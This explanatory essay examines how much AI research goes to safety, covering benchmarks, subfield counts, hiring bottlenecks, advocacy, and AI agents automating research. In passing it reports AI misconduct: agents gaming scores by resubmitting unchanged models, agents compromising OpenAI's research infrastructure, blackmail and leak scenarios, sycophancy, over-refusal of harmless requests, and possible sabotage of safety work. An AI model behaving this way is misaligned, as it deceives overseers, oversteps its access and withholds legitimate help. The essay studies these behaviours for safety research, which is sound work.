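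In another essay, the author worries about safety research that slows companies down. If researchers develop new tests and no government requires them, cautious companies will adopt the tests and slow down, while reckless ones take the lead. The author conceded that the weakest premise may be that safety slows a company down. The two essays describe different kinds of research. A technique that makes products easier to sell will spread without any law and may speed up the industry. A test that delays a release by three months will probably spread only if regulators require it.

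Safety research can also advance capabilities, but probably not by much, because so few people do it. Even if each of the 1,000 safety researchers advanced capabilities as much as a full-time capabilities researcher, together they would add only 2% to the efforts of the other 50,000. To speed up capabilities seriously, they would have to contribute far more per person than the average capabilities researcher. A few breakthroughs might have that much effect, but it is hard to believe that the whole field does.

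### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Some research labelled as safety may do little except raise capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. To see where this could happen, they checked whether more capable models also score better on common safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

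They first gave each model a capabilities score based on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test results that captured the most variation between models. For the 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means reversed rankings.

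| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
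| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not assuming a stereotype when facts are missing | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table are at least as strongly correlated with general capability as an ordinary capability test. Ranking the models by the computing power used to train them predicted their ETHICS scores equally well, so a company could probably improve its score just by training a larger model.

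Whether a safety benchmark is distinct from capability can depend as much on the metric as on the subject. Calibration, for example, is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In language models, one standard measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers can't reliably tell from argument alone whether a benchmark is distinct from capability, and recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability.

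A high correlation can mean two things. If the benchmark measures something that makes AI safer, ordinary capabilities research already improves it, so b is high for that property and extra safety researchers have less to add. If the benchmark measures only capability, work on it shouldn't count as safety research, and paper counts that include it overstate safety's share. *Safetywashing* favours the second interpretation for most of its high correlations. A model with more accurate knowledge could still deceive people, so a good TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of honesty. The negative correlation for sycophancy, however, suggests that ordinary AI development made sycophancy worse, at least among models available in early 2024.

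Two studies from 2026 tested the relationship on newer models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight whose results weren't usable. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability more closely than other benchmarks on the same subject. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to score worse. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

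Their most telling example is BBQ, which is often the only bias test that companies report for a new commercial model. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ indeed followed scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. Benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests were an exception to the general pattern. Models that scored well on them tended to score badly on tests of refusing harmless requests, a trade-off that general capability doesn't explain. (How a benchmark is scored also matters. Tests that use a language model as the judge resembled one another more than tests of the same concept did.)

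The other study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), looked at AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. It measured models' general knowledge with two standard tests and compared it with several outcomes. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 when the panel grew to 40, though the uncertainty range for the larger panel included the earlier figure. Its correlation with resisting attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules was 0.08 in the smaller panel and 0.34 in the larger one. So the result of *Safetywashing* doesn't extend to every kind of safety test. Small panels can also mislead, as when an apparent trade-off between two of the agent benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among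 seven models, disappeared among 18.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. This is evidence against the idea that safety simply comes with capability, though it doesn't prove that the companies' safety work caused the difference.

If spillovers help with some safety problems and make others worse, an average b for the whole field can hide a serious shortage of effort on some of them. Suppose 500 safety researchers work on a problem where b is 2% and another 500 on one where b is −0.5%, alongside 50,000 other AI researchers. Effective effort is then 1,500 on the first problem and 250 on the second. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, one more researcher would achieve about six times as much on the second problem, even though both problems have the same number of safety researchers and the same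 share of AI research.

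## Is all safety research neglected, or only parts of it?

Some safety topics attract far more researchers than others. The 2026 conference count divides its 2,328 safety papers into 17 subfields, and the largest has over 300 times as many papers as the smallest.

| Subfield | What researchers study | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models work internally | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 |
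| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Barriers against misuse | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising models on work that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for abilities that could do serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching what models do in use | 53 |
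| Multi-agent safety | Risks from many AI systems interacting | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people | 34 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules for AI and its developers | 26 |
| Control | Limiting the harm an uncooperative model could do | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI will develop and how to prepare | 8 |
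| Model organisms | Models built with deliberate flaws, for study | 5 |
| Biorisk | AI's role in biological threats | 3 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems can be harmed | 2 |

The six largest subfields account for 89% of the papers. But a topic can have few papers in this table and still have people working on it. The conferences accepted 26 papers on policy and governance in eight years, while about 500 people were working on governance, policy and advocacy according to the 2025 headcount. Those people mostly write for officials and legislators, who don't read conference proceedings. Philosophers who study AI welfare have their own journals, and anyone who studies how AI could help make a biological weapon has good reason not to publish the details.

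The sorting can also undercount work in some areas, because the language model gave each paper only one label. A paper that tests whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus might count as a dangerous-capability evaluation and not as biorisk work.

A high number of papers also doesn't show that a topic has enough researchers. Most interpretability research doesn't need the strongest models, so a university group with a small budget can contribute. This helps explain the 657 papers, but we can't tell from the count how many more it would take to understand a frontier model.

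The ranking also changes quickly. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on scheming, monitoring and dangerous capabilities started from almost nothing. A student who chooses a doctoral topic because few people work on it may find that many do by the time they graduate.

### Who writes the new papers

Most of the growth in safety papers at the conferences comes from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. The compilers searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a link in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve.

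Nine papers are too few for a reliable comparison, but the fall is visible without them. Across all years, about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a link. Without the 2026 papers, it was about 450 of 1,350, or a third, twice the share in 2026. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, too few to explain the difference.

Funding for the linked papers is very concentrated. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder in 10. A topic this funder avoids can therefore be short of money even when the field as a whole is not. Research leadership is more evenly spread. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, led 48 papers, the Montreal institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. The Mila figure is probably too high, because the compilers credited it with some papers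 that its members had only co-written or mentored. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, more than any other organisation.

The compilers conclude that the field should now put more effort into improving the relevance and quality of existing researchers' work, and not only into increasing the number of papers and people. A rough calculation shows why this could be right. Suppose that a paper from outside the specialist organisations is worth 20% as much as one from inside, which matches the 80% discount that Leech applied to academic work. If steering outside researchers towards better questions raised that to 25%, the 804 outside papers from 2026 would gain the equivalent of 40 specialist papers, over a quarter of what the specialists produced.

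However, nobody has shown that such steering works. Academics choose topics partly to suit their grants, students and chances of publication, and an outsider's list of better questions may not change those. It would also be hard to tell whether the steering had worked. The compilers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk but found that language models judge it poorly and that people can disagree about it.

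### Rating neglect area by area

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, AI researcher Critch (2020) tried to judge directly how much work different topics still need. He scored ten research areas for neglect, meaning how little technical progress an area had made relative to how much he thought it needed. He distinguished this from "buzz", although he thought buzz could predict later progress. He scored neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030. He also scored how useful work in each area would be for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The table shows six of the ten areas, with all scores out of ten.

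| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (how to combine many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

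Critch called the scores "entirely subjective", and they record what one researcher believed at the time. Still, they show why neglect alone is a poor guide to how helpful research is. Agent foundations was the most neglected area on his list, but he gave it only 3 for helpfulness because people could also use its results to build harmful systems. He thought robustness would never be very neglected, because companies have to make their products robust to sell them.

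The conference count is roughly consistent with two of Critch's forecasts. Interpretability has grown greatly, while agent foundations has produced 27 papers in eight years. Critch estimated in 2020 that about half of the progress on agent foundations came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that has since shifted its strategy to public communication. The neglect score of 7 that he forecast for agent foundations in 2030 may therefore be too low.

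80,000 Hours similarly estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, but only tens on many other AI risks. It counts the use of AI to seize or concentrate power among the world's most pressing problems, alongside loss of control. If returns are logarithmic and the stakes are equal, one more person on a risk with 50 people would achieve 20 times as much as one more on alignment and control. However, 80,000 Hours also thinks that loss of control may be the greatest risk of all, and if the stakes there were 20 times as large, this advantage would disappear.

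### Are researchers what the field lacks?

Many people are trying to become safety researchers and failing, even though safety's small share of AI research suggests that it needs more of them. A spring 2026 overview of hiring, which drew on unpublished data, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (2025), the author describes completing a highly selective fellowship before university, then spending six months applying for others without success. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes a market failure in which skilled people who want to work on safety never find a role and eventually leave for other fields.

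The acceptance rates do make the surplus look larger than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten fellowships has a 26% chance of getting into at least one. Many programmes also took fewer fellows than they had room for, which suggests they didn't think the remaining applicants were good enough.

The shortage in safety research seems to be of experienced people. MATS Research, the organisation behind the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees reported that too few senior researchers were available to supervise newcomers, even at organisations with money to hire. Each supervisor can take on only a few people, so employers look for recruits who need almost no supervision. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't get approval for new posts.

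Suppose a field has 100 supervisors who can each take on four juniors, and 600 juniors want to join. Only 400 of them can get a place. Another junior would either add to the 200 without one or displace someone slightly less good, whereas another supervisor would create four more places. The field would look small by headcount, but recruiting more beginners would hardly make it more productive.

AI may make the mismatch worse. The people MATS Research interviewed expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, because AI systems can do more of the routine work. Experienced engineers were also better at spotting badly designed code written by AI. The interviews collected impressions from a small sample, and MATS has an interest in what employers want from its graduates. However, the complaint about supervisors also appears in the spring 2026 overview.

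Some of the other shortages are outside research. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), which covers recruiting, training and supporting people in the field, cites an estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 but only about 300 fellows for other work. One policy institute, IAPS, received thousands of applications for a round of its fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised for someone to help run it. The hiring overview found a similar gap in grantmaking, where 30 to 60 people worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and leave promising projects unfunded for lack of time. It also found very few training programmes for information security, a skill required by nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board.

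80,000 Hours argues that fieldbuilders can multiply their impact. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation with a staff of seven, has taught more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time on AI safety. If its courses made each of those careers 10% more likely, the team would deserve credit for about 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the 1,000 presumably includes many jobs outside alignment and control, since 80,000 Hours estimates elsewhere that the whole workforce in those areas is about that size. When supervisors are scarce, a course that produces more juniors may also achieve much less than one that turns experienced managers or engineers into supervisors. 80,000 Hours is itself a fieldbuilding organisation, so there is reason to want stronger evidence than its own conversations with employers.

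### Is political will the bottleneck?

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) goes further, arguing that the field already knows enough to reduce the risk a good deal, but companies and governments don't act on it. Its author, who runs a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, advises readers to discount the argument for that reason.

The essay's main evidence is about known measures. In ratings from the organisation SaferAI, which the author dates to 2024, the best company scored 35% for risk management. A company that combined the best practices of all its rivals would have scored 59%. No government had required companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, although experts had recommended it for years. The essay also cites Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, who thinks companies could remove much of the problem of misaligned AI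 by adopting about 40 known and fairly easy measures.

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had estimated how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at about 45% if companies and governments carry on roughly as now, and at 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement that slowed development. After the essay appeared, he commented that he now expected a much smaller benefit, and the essay's author changed the second figure to 19%. The agreement would still remove more than half of the risk. But this is one person's estimate of the effect of a worldwide policy change, and it doesn't measure how much another advocate would contribute to bringing that change about.

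The essay also reports about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance (202.5 full-time equivalents against 55.75), and suggests a ratio of one to one, or even three advocates per researcher. This argument has the same gap as the argument from safety's small share of AI research, because the headcount doesn't show how much good more of each kind of work would do. If both kinds of work have logarithmic returns, one more advocate is worth more than one more researcher unless a 1% increase in research does over 3.6 times as much good as a 1% increase in advocacy.

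Advocates also have opponents, so the returns to extra advocacy may follow a different curve. In 2023, senior European Commission staff held 84 meetings about AI with industry and 12 with civil society. If each side's influence were proportional to its share of these meetings, one more meeting for civil society would raise its share from 12.5% to 13.4%. If industry had also held only 12, one more would raise civil society's share from 50% to 52%. In this simple model, an extra meeting is worth less to advocates when they are heavily outnumbered, even though being outnumbered shows that they are losing.

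Readers challenged the claim that known measures are enough. One doubted that current best practices would provide most of the safety needed, and another worried that today's tests may not suit future systems that keep learning after release. The author replied that the argument concerns current and near-term systems, and that the only way to find out whether tests and incident reports suffice is to require them. This is a fair defence of adopting the measures, but it leaves open how much more research the later systems will need.

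Another dispute was over how little policymakers and campaigners discuss the worst risks. The author searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader used a language model to search for the idea instead of the word, and found concern about loss of control in 108 submissions, or 7%. The author then reread the most relevant submissions and counted about nine that discussed extinction or something comparable. So explicit discussion of existential risk was rare, but concern about loss of control was much more common than the keyword search suggested.

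Making policymakers aware of catastrophic risk may not be enough either. The essay's author believes most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about it, but Trump heard Amodei's call for a slowdown and rejected it.

Research and advocacy also help each other. The author uses an experiment on blackmail by AI agents in every presentation to policymakers and would like more such demonstrations. Critch argued in 2020 that a company can resist a proposed rule by claiming that no one knows how to comply, and that researchers weaken this excuse when they publish a method that works.

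A professional advocate who mostly agreed with the essay added that research can show which messages work. The advocate cited a randomised trial of about 3,500 people by Social Change Lab, which tested whether reading about 11 harms from AI made people willing to act. People brought up job loss on their own more often than any other harm, but reading about it was among the least effective ways to move them to act. Reading about AI in warfare increased concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. A campaign that knew this could achieve more with each hour of advocacy, so some research may be worth funding even if political will is the main constraint.

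### What to ask instead of the share

A funder can learn more by asking an organisation what stopped it from doing more last year. If it had money but no supervisors, another general grant may go unspent, while a grant to recruit or train a supervisor could create several posts. If it had supervisors and good applicants but no money, a general grant would pay for researchers immediately. If it produced sound recommendations that no company or regulator adopted, the funder should ask who is trying to get them adopted before paying for more research.

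How much a job-seeker adds by taking a job depends on who would otherwise do it. 80,000 Hours reports that some posts attract hundreds of applicants, but that the best candidate is often much stronger than the second best, especially for senior roles. Someone who takes a post that would otherwise stay empty adds all of its value, but if a runner-up would have done the job 95% as well, they add 5%, plus whatever the runner-up achieves elsewhere. The difference can be large even between two jobs at the same organisation, as it apparently was at IAPS, where thousands of people wanted to be fellows and hardly anyone suitable wanted to run the fellowship.

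## How should the share be measured when AI systems do the research?

Headcount is a fair measure of research effort when people do the research and each does about the same amount. But AI companies now run AI agents alongside their researchers, and the number of agents a team can run depends on its computing power. So a team of ten with plenty of computing power may get more done than a team of fifty with little.

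Paper counts have a similar problem. In an experiment from August 2026, agents looking for ways to make AI models safer wrote a short paper on each of the 1,601 methods they proposed. The conference count, without NeurIPS, has 999 safety papers for 2026. If every paper counted equally, this one experiment would count for more than most of a year's safety research at the main conferences.

### How much research AI already does

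In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on AI's role in their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In over 90% of the work, Claude did at least large pieces under close direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

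OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. A headcount would leave out three-quarters of the work if an agent's hour were worth as much as a researcher's, but it is probably worth much less, since running time includes work that nobody uses. People also had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measures.

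Both companies were measuring themselves. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the industry has no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's range of uncertainty was roughly 1.3 to 3 times and that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

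However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers can't check the conclusion. They have some reason to want to check it, because METR (2026) had judged in a May 2026 review that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. One of METR's complaints was the sample size of the survey that Anthropic had relied on.

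METR's estimate is about progress in capabilities. The ratio of safety to capabilities work also depends on how much AI has sped up safety research, which may be more or less than it has sped up capabilities research.

### When automation favours one side

Suppose that safety has 3% of a company's researchers and 3% of its compute, and that AI then multiplies the output of capabilities research by 10 and of safety research by 4. Safety effort rises from 3 units to 12, and capabilities effort from 97 to 970. The ratio of safety to capabilities effort (s/c) falls from 0.031 to 0.012, or by 60%, although safety still has 3% of the researchers and compute. To restore the old ratio, the company would have to give safety about 7% of its researchers and compute.

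The multipliers could differ like this because AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint. If people still had to do a tenth of capabilities research and a quarter of safety research themselves, even infinitely fast AI could speed up capabilities research only 10 times and safety research only 4 times.

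If safety has to keep pace with capabilities, the fall in the ratio makes the world less safe, but a newcomer to safety research doesn't necessarily achieve more. With logarithmic returns, one more researcher adds a/R to a field of R people. That stays true if AI lets each of them do four times as much, because the curve rises without changing its slope. But if agents do the same extra work without any people, they are equivalent to 3R more researchers, and a newcomer who works without agents adds a/(4R), a quarter as much. For someone choosing a career, it matters a lot whether agents increase what each researcher can do or do the research without them.

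The interventions at OpenAI suggest that agents still need human help with longer tasks, though they may already need less of it for some kinds of safety research.

### Agents that do safety research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could train bad behaviour out of AI models. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (requests designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, for about half an hour per method. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

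The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed, averaged over several benchmarks. They disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

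For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, after up to eight hours' work each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

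Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have done well by luck. Researchers at leading companies might also have had better ideas. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score, though none of the reported methods came from cheating.

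In another test, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving a version of Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The improved model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of AI could help align the next, but the agents only had to fix ten known failures, and the audit tested for the same ten.

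Nobody has benchmarks for failures that nobody has noticed, and some safety questions don't have answers that people can easily check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could make systematic mistakes on such questions without intending to deceive. If neither people nor other agents noticed, developers would wrongly believe that their next model was safe. That research would still count as safety effort by any measure of compute.

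### Will capabilities research speed up first?

A 2026 forecast ranked areas of AI research by how soon AI was expected to speed them up tenfold. Its author rated five safety areas and five capabilities areas on seven factors, then combined these ratings with those from three chatbots. A higher score means AI should be able to speed up the area more easily.

| Area | Kind of research | Score out of 10 |
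|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding (software that lets a model act as an agent) | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and use | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training (refining a model after its main training) | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety | 5.93 |
| Control | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms (for the main training) | Capabilities | 5.37 |
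| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

Four of the five capabilities areas rank above every safety area. The author's main reason is that capabilities researchers get faster feedback. Someone who makes training cheaper can see the cost fall, but someone who works on alignment theory may not know for years whether the work was any good. Safety research also depends more on new insights, companies have less to gain from automating it, and an AI with hidden goals would have more reason to sabotage it. However, safety research needs less compute, so extra labour from AI should help it more.

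The result is less secure than the table suggests. Feedback and compute have the greatest weight in the model, and they nearly cancel out, with feedback favouring capabilities by 4.1 points on average and compute favouring safety by 3.6. Most of the remaining gap comes in roughly equal parts from insight, sabotage and companies' incentives. Capabilities would still be ahead if sabotage were left out, but safety would be ahead if compute had a little over twice its weight. That possibility is worth taking seriously because OpenAI thinks compute may become a more important constraint as AI removes others. The author spent about a week on the forecast and stressed its uncertainty. The scores also give only an order, so they can't be used to predict whether the multipliers will be close to 10 and 4.

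One reader objected that feedback on capabilities will get slower. Once a model can do most tasks that take a week, testing whether the next model is better will take a long time, while many useful safety experiments will still take minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might instead improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short, but more serious failures may appear only when a model has been working for days. The disagreement is partly about whether short tests can show what a model would do over a long period, which is still unsettled.

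Another reader pointed out that some safety work benefits from large amounts of mediocre output. Researchers who study how to catch a model sabotaging code, for example, can use thousands of examples of sabotage even if none would fool an expert. The author agreed that such output would help control research, though it would also help data generation, which is capabilities work.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

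When agents do much of the research, how a company divides its compute may be more informative than how it divides its staff. In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research when it announced a team for "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use large amounts of compute to scale up its work.

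Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported the same month that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. American senators then asked whether the company would honour its commitment. Altman wrote that summer that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company.

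Altman presented this as the promise OpenAI made in 2023, but that promise was 20% of a fixed amount. Suppose a company has 100 chips, reserves 20 of them for safety and doubles its total every year. Safety has 20% of the chips in the first year and only 2.5% in the fourth, even though the company has kept its promise. Under Altman's version, the amount reserved for safety would grow with the company. However, his version covers "safety efforts" of every kind, so OpenAI could meet it with filters and monitoring for its products while devoting very little compute to superalignment.

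### What companies disclose now

Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026 went to safety, which included alignment, interpretability and evaluations. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12% (Infobae, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*, 2026).

The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* explains that Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted compute as capabilities work when it advanced safety and capabilities equally. If such work used 10% of the compute, counting half of it as safety would raise safety's share from 6% to 11%.

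The company also cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training frontier models. Suppose 15 of 100 researchers work on safety, the rest work on capabilities, and each safety researcher uses a third as much compute as a capabilities researcher. Safety then has 15% of the staff but under 6% of the compute. A low compute share may reflect how researchers work as well as the company's priorities.

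The 12% is harder to interpret. It might mean that Anthropic's safety researchers have been especially quick to use agents, which would be evidence against the forecast that capabilities research will speed up first. Or it might only mean that the largest training runs, which use huge amounts of compute, aren't counted as research carried out by AI. Data from one week at one company isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

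OpenAI's September post breaks down some of its compute by model but gives no share for safety. It does show how misleading a figure for a short period could be. After the company discovered in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down part of its training system and then restored it with restrictions. For over two weeks, most of the compute for experiments on its newest models, the Astra class, went to testing safety and security improvements. Safety's share of those experiments must have been very high while OpenAI was doing much less of this kind of training overall.

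Further restrictions in August cut the compute for Astra-class models by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so total compute for the training that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow capabilities research as a whole, and researchers who lose access to the model don't necessarily turn to safety.

Even a reliable figure for one company is a poor guide to the whole field. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers, including OpenAI, together probably used less than half. Much of that compute went to serving customers, not research.

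Outsiders would also need a way to verify what companies report. To verify a slowdown, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that every company log the chip-hours and purpose of each job it runs, and publish the totals. They think that basic logs would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm the slowdown in their invented example, which cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. But if the 6% refers to a company's total compute, the error could be as large as everything that Anthropic reported spending on safety.

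## What share of AI research should go to safety?

The best-known answer is at least a third. In October 2023, and again in *Science* the following May, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend that much of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that the open problems in safety are unlikely to disappear as AI improves, because training bigger models isn't enough to solve them, and that researchers had done comparatively little work on many of them. They also thought preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

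The money was to pay for work on more than alignment. The list of problems includes supervising models that produce false but convincing work, keeping models reliable in new situations, and understanding how they work internally. It also includes reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities, assessing risks to society, and defending against people who use AI to attack others.

The paper doesn't explain why the right share is a third and not a fifth or a half. It describes a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, which is only roughly true, because capabilities research would get twice as much if it received the rest of the budget.

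One can still work out what a funder would have to believe for a third to be right. Let a and m again be the good that a given percentage increase does in safety and in capabilities research. With logarithmic returns, the last researcher in each field does equal good when s/c equals a/m. Safety's best share is then

a / (a + m).

The right share for safety is a third if m is twice a, and 3% if m is about 32 times a. If faster capabilities research does net harm, as some people think, then m is negative. In that case the formula no longer applies, and the best split gives nothing to capabilities research.

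The estimate in the same paper that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety comes from CSET's 2022 study of research clusters and from ETO's almanac. It is therefore a share of AI papers of every kind, whereas the target is a share of budgets and covers some work that ETO leaves out. Going from 2% to a third would be a 17-fold rise, but few of the organisations that the proposal addresses are likely to start at 2%. In the count of generative AI papers at eleven leading companies and universities, safety already had 12.5%, which would put the gap at less than threefold. (The companies' secrecy about capabilities research probably makes that gap look too small.)

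No major AI company or government is known to have adopted the target. OpenAI promised less, 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, and reportedly didn't keep that promise. Anthropic's figure for safety was about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026.

The proposal also doesn't specify what a company should cut to make room for more safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives the example of a company that puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, so safety has 9% of its research compute. The company could raise that share to a third by moving compute from capabilities to safety, which would slow capabilities research. Capabilities would then have 37% of the total and safety 18%. Or the company could avoid slowing capabilities research by leaving it at 50% and taking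 the compute from customers. Safety would then need 25% of the total, and customers would drop from 45% to 25%.

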